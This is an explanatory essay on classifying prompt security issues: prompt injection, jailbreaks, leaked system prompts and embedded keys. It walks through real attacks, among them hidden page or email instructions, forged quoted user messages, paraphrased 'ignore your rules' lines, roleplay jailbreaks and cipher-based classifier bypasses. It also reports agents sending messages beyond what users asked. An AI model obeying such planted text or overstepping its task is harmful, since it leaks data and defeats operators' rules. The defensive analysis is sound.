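# What Counts as a Security Issue in a Prompt: Defining and Classifying Prompt Injection, Jailbreaks, Leaked System Prompts and Embedded Credentials

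## Prompts, trust and the meaning of "security issue"

A prompt is the text that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives as input. The model continues the text, and the continuation becomes an answer on a screen or a command that other software carries out. In most products, the prompt includes both the user's question and a good deal of text the user never sees. An attacker who controls part of the input can sometimes override the rest. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, credits a team at the company Preamble with discovering this and reporting it privately to OpenAI in May 2022.

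Since then, people have applied the phrase "security issue" to prompts for at least four reasons. The text may be an attack on the model that processes it. It may contain a password. Someone may have taken it without the owner's permission, or its author may want help breaking into something. These cases have little in common beyond the label, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model processes text and what security specialists mean by their terms.

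### One stream, many sources

Before a customer's first message to an airline's chat assistant, the airline's software inserts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from a developer or provider, such as to be polite, discuss only flights and never promise a refund. The customer's message follows. If the assistant looks something up, the software adds the result, which might be a fare table, a web page or the body of an email. The model reads all of this as a single stream of text, called the context window, before it answers. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build such texts, represents the context window as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the pieces of outside data.

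OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains how a model receives messages. Each message carries a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that marks its source, and the application, not the model, assigns that role. Software then converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer's instruction and a sentence from a stranger's web page both become tokens in the same sequence, as do the role labels. Damianakis and Psounis point out that any of those tokens can in principle influence what the model does next. This property also makes models useful, because a model could not summarise a document well if the document could not influence it.

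Mixing data with commands caused security problems before language models existed. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) draws a comparison with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could control the switch. In the 1980s, a redesign called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address, exploits the same kind of mixing. Programmers have precise rules for preventing SQL injection, but Rehberger notes that no such rules exist for prompts.

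Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warns, in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data" inside a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that a model only predicts the next token, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they prevented SQL injection in databases.

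### A ranking without a lock

Vendors instead rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's ranking starts with root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, followed by system messages from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that even an implicit cue can displace. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority. The model is meant to collect every candidate instruction in the conversation, give each the rank of the message that contains it, and drop any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction or that a later message of equal rank replaces. It should treat an instruction on a web page as information about the page, unless someone with authority has told the model to act on it.

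OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, although manipulation by third parties now has its own entry in the list of risks. Other companies publish similar rankings. Damianakis and Psounis combined several into one table, but warned that the table is not a standard and that vendors disagree on points such as how far a model should trust its own earlier turns.

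A language model learns through training to favour some sources over others. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's rights and refuses to open a forbidden file however the user phrases the request. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says the model's hierarchy typically comes from dedicated training and cites several evaluations in which it proved brittle. OpenAI similarly concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not fully match the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

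*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests how often models follow the ranking, using 2,323 scenarios in which two sources conflict. In some, the system prompt forbids a word and the user tries to get the model to use it. In others, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, and the tool result contains a conflicting instruction. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average, and the user over tool results 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Several models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than at resisting instructions to change the language or facts of a reply.

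The averages make the strongest systems look worse than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Still, even at the best score in the McCauley study, roughly two in a hundred conflicts go the wrong way. An operating system that got file permissions wrong that often would have a serious bug, and an attacker can search for the wordings that get through.

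### What security specialists mean by their words

Specialists sort harm to information under three properties, and Rehberger illustrates each with attacks on real products.

- **Confidentiality** means that private information stays private. An email with hidden instructions got Microsoft 365 Copilot to fetch data from the user's inbox and pack it into a link that, once clicked, sent it to the attacker.
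- **Integrity** means that nobody improperly alters information. Text planted in a Google document turned the AI's output into a scam message urging the reader to phone a number.
- **Availability** means that a service works when people need it. An instruction inside an email made Copilot refuse to summarise that email.

A *weakness* is a general type of flaw. *About CWE*, from MITRE, the organisation behind the standard public list of weaknesses, defines it as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Usage varies, though, and the glossary entry *weakness* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives at least four definitions, one of which is poor coding practice. A *vulnerability* is narrower. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines it as an instance of one or more weaknesses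 in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flaw must be in a particular product and must let someone cross a boundary that the product should enforce.

An *exploit* is whatever takes advantage of the vulnerability. Traditionally that meant code, but with language models it can be a paragraph of ordinary English. The most common mistake is to call the paragraph itself a vulnerability. The CVE rules forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, and the same reasoning applies to malicious prose, because the text used in an attack is not a defect in the product being attacked. An *incident* is an event in which somebody's security actually suffered, and a product can have a vulnerability for years without one.

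A *policy violation*, by contrast, breaks a provider's rules about how people may use its products. OpenAI, for example, sets out such rules in usage policies that are separate from its Model Spec. Someone can break them by asking for forbidden help, even if the model refuses and every part of the product works as designed. The CVE definition also mentions violations of "security policy", but there the phrase refers to rules about who may do what inside a system. The two senses of "policy" are easy to confuse, and anyone who does so will count rude or illegal requests as security flaws.

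The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of flaw, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual cases. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives the example of SQL injection, which as a type is CWE-89, whereas one such flaw in one product would get a CVE number once it was public. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them the makers of the affected products, assign the numbers and write a short record for each. The record must name at least one product and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably by its CWE entry. A *security advisory* is a notice in which a supplier or researcher tells users about a vulnerability, typically with the affected versions and the remedy. Suppliers that assign CVE numbers must publish such information where anyone can read it without logging in.

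EchoLeak shows how the terms fit together. Researchers found that crafted text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything. The weakness is the general failure to keep instructions separate from data. The vulnerability is the flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), and the exploit is the crafted text. Any theft of a real company's files by that route would be an incident. The CVE rules also bar anyone from deciding whether to assign a number solely because the product is AI, though which reports vendors and registers accept in practice is more complicated.

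### One file, four questions

Suppose a file in a public code repository, travel-bot.txt, contains all four kinds of security issue. Most of the file is the system prompt of a travel agency's booking assistant, which a user copied out of the product. The agency's developer had left a key in the prompt, which software can use in place of a password to open the booking database. Below the prompt, somebody has added a line telling any model that reads the file to ignore its rules. The last paragraph asks for help getting into a named person's email account.

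Whether the added line is an attack depends on its context. It is inert in the repository, and on a slide in a security course it is an illustration. It becomes an attack when a programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the repository, because the line then enters the assistant's context window as a tool result, where it competes with instructions that outrank it. If the line is sent to a model with no system prompt and no other task, there is no trusted instruction to override, so on Damianakis and Psounis's account it is not prompt injection, although it may still be an attempt to bypass the model's safety training. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks (2026)* describes a model retrieving the same email in two conversations. The email is plain data in the first, but in the second it implies an order to share project details that the system prompt protects.

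Whether the key is a security issue depends on whether it works. The agency may have cancelled it last week, or the developer may have typed a dummy value to show where a real key would go, and either could look the same as a live key. If the key is live, anyone who finds the file can open the database, with or without a language model. Rehberger advises developers to keep sensitive data out of system prompts, because a system prompt sits inside the same trust boundary as the user's input and users can often retrieve it.

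The copied instructions raise a question of provenance. A user may have coaxed them out of the assistant against the agency's wishes, or an employee may have leaked them. Or the agency may have posted them itself, as a sample of its work. All three histories can leave exactly the same words in the file, and nobody can tell which one is true by reading more carefully. (Whether an unwanted disclosure does the agency any harm is a further dispute.)

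In the last case, the email account, the legitimacy of the request depends on authorisation. The person asking may own the account and have lost the password, or may be a tester hired by the owner to check its security. A stalker could send the same request. The model is being asked to help with a possible attack and is not itself the target. It is poorly placed to judge whether the user is authorised because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it can rely only on the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent.

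These four facts can vary more or less independently, so the same text can receive sixteen different combinations of labels. If the agency published the prompt as teaching material with a dummy key, an instructor added the line about ignoring rules for students to discuss, and the email account is a test account belonging to the course, then travel-bot.txt contains no security issues, but under different facts it could contain four. A program or a careful human reader with only the text to go on will reach the same verdict in both cases. Anyone who labels prompts therefore has to choose the unit of classification first, either the text alone or the text together with its author, its task and the system that reads it.

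## Prompt injection: text that overrides someone else's instructions

A prompt injection is attacker-written text that overrides the trusted instructions of an application or its user. As the line added to travel-bot.txt showed, whether a text counts as a prompt injection depends on which system reads it and for whom. Researchers took about four years to state this explicitly, partly because the first cases were so clear that the question rarely came up.

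### From a translation trick to a class of attack

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted several examples of OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoning its task. In the simplest, he asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, and the text was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain instructions meant to trick it.

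A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the trick in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He called it a security exploit because developers were already building software by joining a user's words to a prewritten prompt. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. On 22 September, Preamble published *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which gave the dates of the private warnings the company had sent OpenAI in May.

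Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, sorted the attacks by the attacker's goal. In *goal hijacking*, the model drops its task and prints text the attacker chose. In *prompt leaking*, it prints the application's hidden instructions. They tried both on 35 sample prompts for GPT-3 applications. Their best leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time. Hijacking worked 58.6% of the time when the target sentence was hateful and 70% when it was harmless. The rates are now only of historical interest, but the harmless sentence was an early sign that a prompt injection doesn't have to involve harmful content.

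When nearly everyone still pictured the attacker as the person typing, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked in *Not what you've signed up for*, "what if it is not the user prompting?" Bing Chat could read the page on screen from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and the team found that instructions on the page took effect even when the human reader could not see them. An innocent user who opened the page and asked for a summary became the victim. The team called this *indirect prompt injection*, as opposed to the *direct* kind that a user types.

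The attacks became much more dangerous once instructions could be planted in content the model reads, such as a web page, instead of typed into the chat. A person who hijacks a chatbot in their own session mostly affects that session, whereas a planted instruction reaches anyone who loads the page. Greshake and colleagues also saw that an email assistant can both read and send messages, so a planted email could make it forward the same text to the next victim, spreading like a computer worm.

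One of their examples is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect. A website can slip extra words into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. The attack arrives in the user's own message, as a direct injection does, but a stranger wrote it and the user is the target. The terms "direct" and "indirect" describe both where the text appears and who wrote it, which usually, but not always, go together.

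### A definition in symbols

Damianakis and Psounis base their definition on the context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. In an example that extends one from Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), *The Devil is in the Context*, a company runs an AI assistant for its accounts department, and a member of staff asks about a bill.

- **s**, the system prompt, tells the assistant to help staff with invoices and never to make payments.
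- **u**, the user's message, asks for a summary of an invoice.
- **d**, the data, is the invoice, which shows a total of $500.
- **x**, the attacker's text, is a line inside the invoice that tells the assistant to report the total as $50, so that the bill slips past the manager who checks large ones.
- **R** is the assistant's response, and **O** is the attacker's objective, in this case a summary with the wrong total.

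An injection is an operation, T(C, x), that inserts x into u (direct) or into one of the pieces of d (indirect). The attacker writes x so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction and produces a response that violates either the rules in s or the original intent of u. A summary that gives the total as $50 breaks no rule in s, because the assistant has paid nobody, but it still meets this condition because it violates what the user meant by asking for a summary.

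A judging function, JUDGE(R, O), returns True when the response achieves the attacker's objective in violation of the rules. The attacker wants the text that makes this most likely:

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

Here V is the model's vocabulary of tokens, k is the length of x, and "sup" means the highest value any such text can reach. The formula uses a probability because models choose their words partly at random, so an injection in the same invoice may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no tester can try them all.

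The formula measures whether an injection succeeds, but someone who labels texts usually needs to know whether one is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the two: an input can contain an injected instruction that the model never follows, and a detector that spots it may be reacting only to its wording. If the assistant reports $500, the attack has failed, but the invoice still contains an injection.

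A model can also fail by ignoring an embedded instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes a model that executes the instruction from one that processes it as part of the material and one that ignores it. Processing and ignoring both defeat the attacker, but ignoring the instruction also discards content the user may have asked about. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured a loss of this kind by giving two models 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asking for summaries with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attackers wanted. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, flagged only 54.6%.

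*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives an older definition based on two tasks. The *target task* consists of an instruction and some data. For example, a hiring manager might ask whether an applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool, and attach the applicant's CV. The *injected task* is the one the attacker wants done. Normally the model receives sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ, the target instruction joined to the target data. If the applicant adds to the CV an order to answer "yes", perhaps in white letters on a white page, the data becomes a compromised version, x̃, and the model receives sᵗ ⊕ x̃. (Here x stands for data, whereas Damianakis and Psounis use it for the attacker's text.) The attack succeeds if the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

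This version is easier to test, because a program can check which task the model completed. It is also narrower, because the words "instead of", read strictly, exclude an attack that leaves the original task intact. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and a planted line makes the agent also send a copy to the attacker. The supervisor gets the report, so the agent has completed the target task. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, this is still an injection, because the user never intended the second copy.

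Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, apply the two-task scheme to people who type their own messages. If the original task is to summarise a book and a user gets the model to write a cheesecake recipe instead, the user has injected a task. The recipe is harmless, but on their account an injected task only has to differ from what the system prompt specified. That seems too broad, because a user who politely asks a book assistant for a recipe may just have changed the subject. Requiring the response to violate s gives a better result, since the recipe then counts as an injection only if the developer had told the assistant to stick to books.

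Both direct and indirect injection require that someone has already given the model an instruction that should take priority over the attacker's text. In an indirect injection, that instruction can be the user's request or the developer's rules. In a direct injection, the attacker has written the user's message, so only the system prompt's instructions are left to override. If there is no system prompt, the message may be a jailbreak (a class that overlaps with injection), but it is not an injection.

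### The same sentence as data and as command

Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft's security response centre, argue that no text is an injection by itself. One of their examples is a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants a summary, the agent should summarise that line along with the rest of the document, and should not email the report, because the user didn't ask for that. If the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. The document is the same in both cases, and only the user's request differs.

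Their other example keeps the user's request constant. An email reads, "Please get back to me with the IPO details," referring to a company's plans to sell shares to the public. This may be a routine request if it comes from a colleague working on the sale, or an attempt to steal confidential information if it comes from an outsider. The difference depends on who sent the email, which cannot be determined from its body.

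For this reason, Chang and colleagues classify an instruction only in the context of the user's authorised task and the system that handles it, including the system's trusted sources, tools and memory. They say earlier taxonomies considered only the attacker's side.

Even text that seems hostile in any setting can have an innocent use. An order to disregard all earlier instructions and post the user's passwords to a strange address has few such uses, but it could be a line in a training course or in the test set of a company that sells filters. Hostile wording is good evidence that somebody once intended an attack, and a filter can reasonably use it. However, it does not show that an attack is now taking place, and an input without such wording may still be unsafe.

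Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied what a program can learn from the text alone. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. For example, one email might say that an automated reply confirming receipt would be fine, while the other says that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send one. They then tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector made by Meta, could pick out the emails that claim authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5.

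The result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it appears, because Meta trained them to catch the vocabulary of override attacks, and these emails contain none. Whether the assistant should reply also depends on the user's request. Replying to either email was wrong when the user had asked only for a summary, but right when the user had asked for replies. A detector that never sees the request therefore lacks the information needed to determine whether a reply is appropriate.

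Models often failed even when they were given the user's request. Llama 3.3 70B, told only to summarise, sent a reply to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that falsely claimed authority. The false claim therefore accounts for about four percentage points, and in most of the failures the model went beyond the user's request without being deceived. SecAlign did worse, at 85.1% and 88.2%.

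### Four hard cases

**A user overrides a developer's rule.** In 2023 a customer told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, this is a direct injection because it overrides the dealership's instructions. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter only the data, so for them the classification depends on whether the application treats the user's words as data or as instructions. An attack on Goodside's translation prompt counts as prompt injection because the user's words are the data to be translated, but the dealership case does not, because a chatbot takes the user's words as instructions.

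The broader definition is more useful here because the dealership had a real interest in its rules and lost control of them. But it should not cover changes that users are allowed to make. Developers leave many things for users to decide, and OpenAI's hierarchy includes defaults that a user may change. If a chatbot replies in English by default but lets users choose the language, a customer who asks for French has not overridden anyone's instructions. Anyone labelling direct injections therefore needs to know what the system prompt says and which of its rules are fixed.

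Attackers can still get current models to disregard their instructions fairly often. Serpa and colleagues put a random code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models to protect it. An AI agent guided by humans extracted the code from 296 of them. Many of the models were cheap or niche, and a single successful extraction was enough to count a model among the 296.

**A web page contains false information but no instructions.** Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent gets the account number from a page where a fraudster has posted a false one. The agent follows the user's instructions but sends the money to the fraudster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, warns that false data can corrupt an agent's actions in this way even if the agent obeys no outside instruction. The payment is a security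 failure, but it is not an injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because the model never treated the page as an instruction.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian define prompt injection differently, using a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity*. The theory judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. On their account, a prompt injection misrepresents one of these so that the wrong action looks appropriate. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but if it isn't, the email is an attack, even though it relies on a factual claim.

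In one test, an AI attacker rewrote emails over several rounds to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message it had no permission to send. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the assistant then treated as the user's own.

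That forgery is also an injection under the narrow definition, because the model treats x as part of u. The refund claim isn't, because it would fool a human clerk just as easily. If it counted as prompt injection, so would every lie anyone tells an agent. Defenders have to worry about both, but the narrow definition works better for labelling because it separates ordinary fraud from attacks that depend on a model misidentifying the source of its instructions.

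**The instruction comes from a trusted colleague whose account has been compromised.** The address is genuine, and the system treats internal mail as trusted. Chang and colleagues point out that trusting a source does not authorise everything it asks for, because the user's task and the organisation's policies still limit what the agent may do. If the user only wanted a summary of the inbox, the agent should not send the IPO details to anyone, whether or not the account was compromised.

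The case is harder if the user has told the agent to give this colleague whatever the share sale requires. The intruder's email then stays within what the user allowed, and the agent follows all its instructions. The email is still an injection on Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because the user intended to help the colleague and not a thief. But the complete log of the session could be identical to that of an honest one, so nobody could identify the injection until someone discovered the break-in. A digital signature might not help either, since, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, authentication establishes where a message came from and not whether it is safe.

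An agent can make the same mistake about authority when there is no attacker and no injected text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian devised 100 scenarios in which an honest colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised one but not the other, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

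**An owner leaves a hidden note for their own agent.** A web designer might put a comment in a page's code, invisible in the browser, that reminds a coding agent to run the tests before publishing. A filter could easily flag the comment because it is a hidden instruction inside data, but the agent's own user wrote it and wants it followed. Chang and colleagues treat visibility as a separate property, and a relative one, because anybody who opens the page's source can read the comment.

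Text can be a prompt injection even when its writer owns the document that contains it. Serpa and colleagues list a 2025 incident in which researchers at 14 universities hid requests for positive reviews, in white text, inside their own papers. The requests were aimed at AI tools belonging to the reviewers, who had asked for an honest assessment.

### What the comparison with SQL injection explains

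Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Goodside's translation prompt, like a carelessly written database program, joins fixed text to whatever a stranger types. An attacker therefore needs no special access, and the problem starts with how the application assembles its input.

It also suggests a cure, the *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads that text as a command. Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two such slots and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Within days, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to having no idea how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023, an update to the original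 post described parameterised prompts as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the existing design of language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, reports that many security professionals assume prompt injection and SQL injection are conceptually similar. The NCSC considers this comparison dangerous because it leads them to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which doesn't exist since a model only predicts the next token.

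David C prefers an older idea, the *confused deputy*, in which someone with fewer privileges than a program tricks it into using its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what it can do once an attacker has confused it. One simple rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

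Some researchers still think separation is worth pursuing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls it a major research direction and lists possible approaches, such as marking parts of the context as non-executable or training models to respect labels for untrusted documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests learning from parameterised queries. But it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation that relies on the model, and it recommends strict controls outside the model in the meantime. The paper and the NCSC largely agree on what developers should do today.

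Perfect separation might not be desirable anyway. An agent that learns to use a new service by reading its online manual is following instructions found in data, and a rule against doing so would make it much less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that the problem would remain even with perfect separation. Suppose a department head has approved a refund in one case, and an attacker has invented the approval in another. If the two cases look identical to the agent, it must issue the refund with the same probability, p, in both. It then wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the attacker with probability p. These error rates add up to one, so reducing either increases the other.

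The proof applies only where such a pair exists, and an agent that can phone the department head has a way to tell the two apart. But each method of checking covers only some claims, and an attacker can choose a claim that the agent cannot check.

### A flaw in the product or a property of the model

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable". On one view, this makes it a property of the technology rather than a defect, because models are useful only if outside text can influence them. Another view is that engineers have been too quick to accept partial protection. Willison (2025) disputes the common remark that no security fix is perfect, pointing out that parameterised queries, used correctly, stop SQL injection completely. If defences against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, no database would be safe. A programmer who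 makes a mistake with parameterised queries can correct it and be fully protected again.

Distinguishing a weakness from a vulnerability removes much of the disagreement. Models' confusion about authority is a general weakness that no patch removes. A product that lets a confused model do serious damage has a vulnerability, which its maker can often fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in which instructions hidden in a file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out through *ping*, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly let ping run without approval. A maker can correct that permission even if the model remains just as easy to mislead. The paper also examines ten other real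 attacks and finds that in all eleven, the product failed to control where information could flow.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the central problem is these systems' inability to keep a stable hierarchy of authority, and that individual exploits are symptoms of it. Its remedy, however, is again to enforce authority outside the model.

Containing prompt injection can also keep an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Chang and colleagues tested several defences on 40 new attack cases, using a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With no added defence, seven attacks succeeded. CaMeL, which plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text and then checks each action against a policy, let only one attack through, but the agent completed just 11 of the 40 tasks that users had set. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions,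 let three attacks through, and the agent completed 36 tasks. With so few cases, the difference between one and three successful attacks means little, but the difference in completed tasks is large and helps explain why a developer might knowingly choose the weaker guarantee.

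## Jailbreaks and safety bypasses: text that defeats a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce something that its developer trained it to refuse for safety reasons in any application, such as a napalm recipe. The input can use any method, including flattery, a cipher or a story. A jailbreak is therefore defined by its goal and target, whereas a prompt injection is defined by its method and can have a harmless goal. An input can be a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither.

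### Where the two come apart

Suppose a user writes directly to a model that has no system prompt, asks it to play a chemist without scruples, and then asks the chemist how to make a nerve agent. This is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no trusted instructions to override.

Suppose an online shop's system prompt tells its assistant to recommend only the shop's own products, and a customer gets it to recommend a competitor's kettle. This is an injection, because the customer has overridden a rule that customers may not change. It isn't a jailbreak, because AI companies don't train their models to refuse such recommendations.

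*Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, by Sander Schulhoff of Learn Prompting, gives an example that is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. A website recommends books to suit a visitor's personality. Instead of describing a personality, the visitor types an order to drop the task and threaten the president. This is prompt injection because the order displaces the developer's instruction, and it is a jailbreak because safety training teaches models to refuse to make such threats.

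Someone other than the user can also write the jailbreak. In a 2023 talk collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison showed a web page with tiny text that told Bing Chat to adopt Sydney, a persona Microsoft had been trying to suppress, and to answer any message, however unethical. A visitor who opened the page and started chatting was then talking to an assistant without its usual restraints.

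Jailbreaks and prompt injections can exploit the same flaw. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, summarises a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of how models tell their own privileged text from a user's. Models relied heavily on style, and some complied when a user added a passage that sounded like the model's private reasoning and declared the request permitted. When the researchers reworded such passages without changing their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. With no system prompt present, this attack is only a jailbreak, but it relies on the same confusion about authority as an injection does.

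### Rival names for the same attacks

In March 2024, Willison argued for keeping the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" separate. Willison's test for injection was whether an application joins trusted text to untrusted text, and the main reason for the distinction was that the two attacks carry different risks. Willison said the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and knew of no real crime that one had made possible. An injection, however, could make an assistant send someone's private email to a stranger. Willison also worried that people who wanted uncensored models would dismiss injection as part of an argument about censorship.

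Schulhoff once considered jailbreaking a type of prompt injection in which someone tricks a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service. A discussion on X that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind, and he now calls jailbreaking and prompt injection distinct vulnerabilities. He says he found no agreed definitions when he wrote the paper on his contest, HackAPrompt, so he followed what seemed to be the consensus.

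Sources still disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. HackAPrompt's own paper calls it a "prompt hacking" competition, an umbrella term for both kinds of attack. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) calls the same event a jailbreaking competition. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* (2024). OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, also groups jailbreaking with prompt injection in its 2025 list for language models, according to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) similarly describes jailbreaks as "a specific category of prompt injection".

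This grouping makes some sense for an organisation that lists risks to applications. An application nearly always has a system prompt, which often includes safety rules, so a user who jailbreaks the model usually overrides the developer's instructions as well. But the grouping doesn't fit a model used without a system prompt, and it can lead a developer to expect too much from the standard defence against injection. That defence limits what the model can do if an injection succeeds, for example by removing its access to email, but this won't stop a jailbroken model from writing a recipe for napalm.

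The label can also mislead readers of research. Downey-Webb and colleagues describe their subject as direct prompt injection, but they measured whether four models would answer harmful questions. A developer can learn little from the results about whether a model will keep following a shop's instructions.

Willison's warning about filters shows why this matters. A company might buy a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. It would catch a sentimental story that leads up to a request for napalm. But it could easily miss a polite line in an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, because nothing in that line is objectionable in itself.

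Some researchers, including Giarrusso and colleagues, use "jailbreak" more broadly, to include attempts to extract a system prompt or break an operator's arbitrary rules. This helps defenders notice that the same tricks serve many purposes, but the resulting success rates combine dangerous recipes with breaches of an operator's rules. "Prompt hacking" has the same drawback, but it is a convenient name for a contest because the organisers can accept an entry without deciding which kind it is.

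Strict separation could also lead a team that handles only one kind of attack to miss a combination of the two. Willison acknowledges that an attacker can use a jailbreak to break a defence against injection, especially one that relies on an AI model to spot injected text. The simplest solution is to define the terms separately and let an input have both labels.

### Which safeguard failed

A *safety bypass* is an input that defeats a safeguard, whether that safeguard is part of the model or separate from it. A bypass that defeats the model's trained refusals is a jailbreak. Most large products also have other safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a model with trained refusals and a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A user can defeat a classifier without changing which requests the model refuses,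 for example by writing a request in a code that the model can read and the classifier can't.

The third kind of safeguard is an operator's rule. A tutoring company might forbid its assistant from discussing drugs with pupils, even though the model would discuss them with an adult. A pupil who gets around that rule has carried out both an injection and a safety bypass. The shop's rule about competitors protects only the shop's sales, so getting around it is an injection but not a safety bypass.

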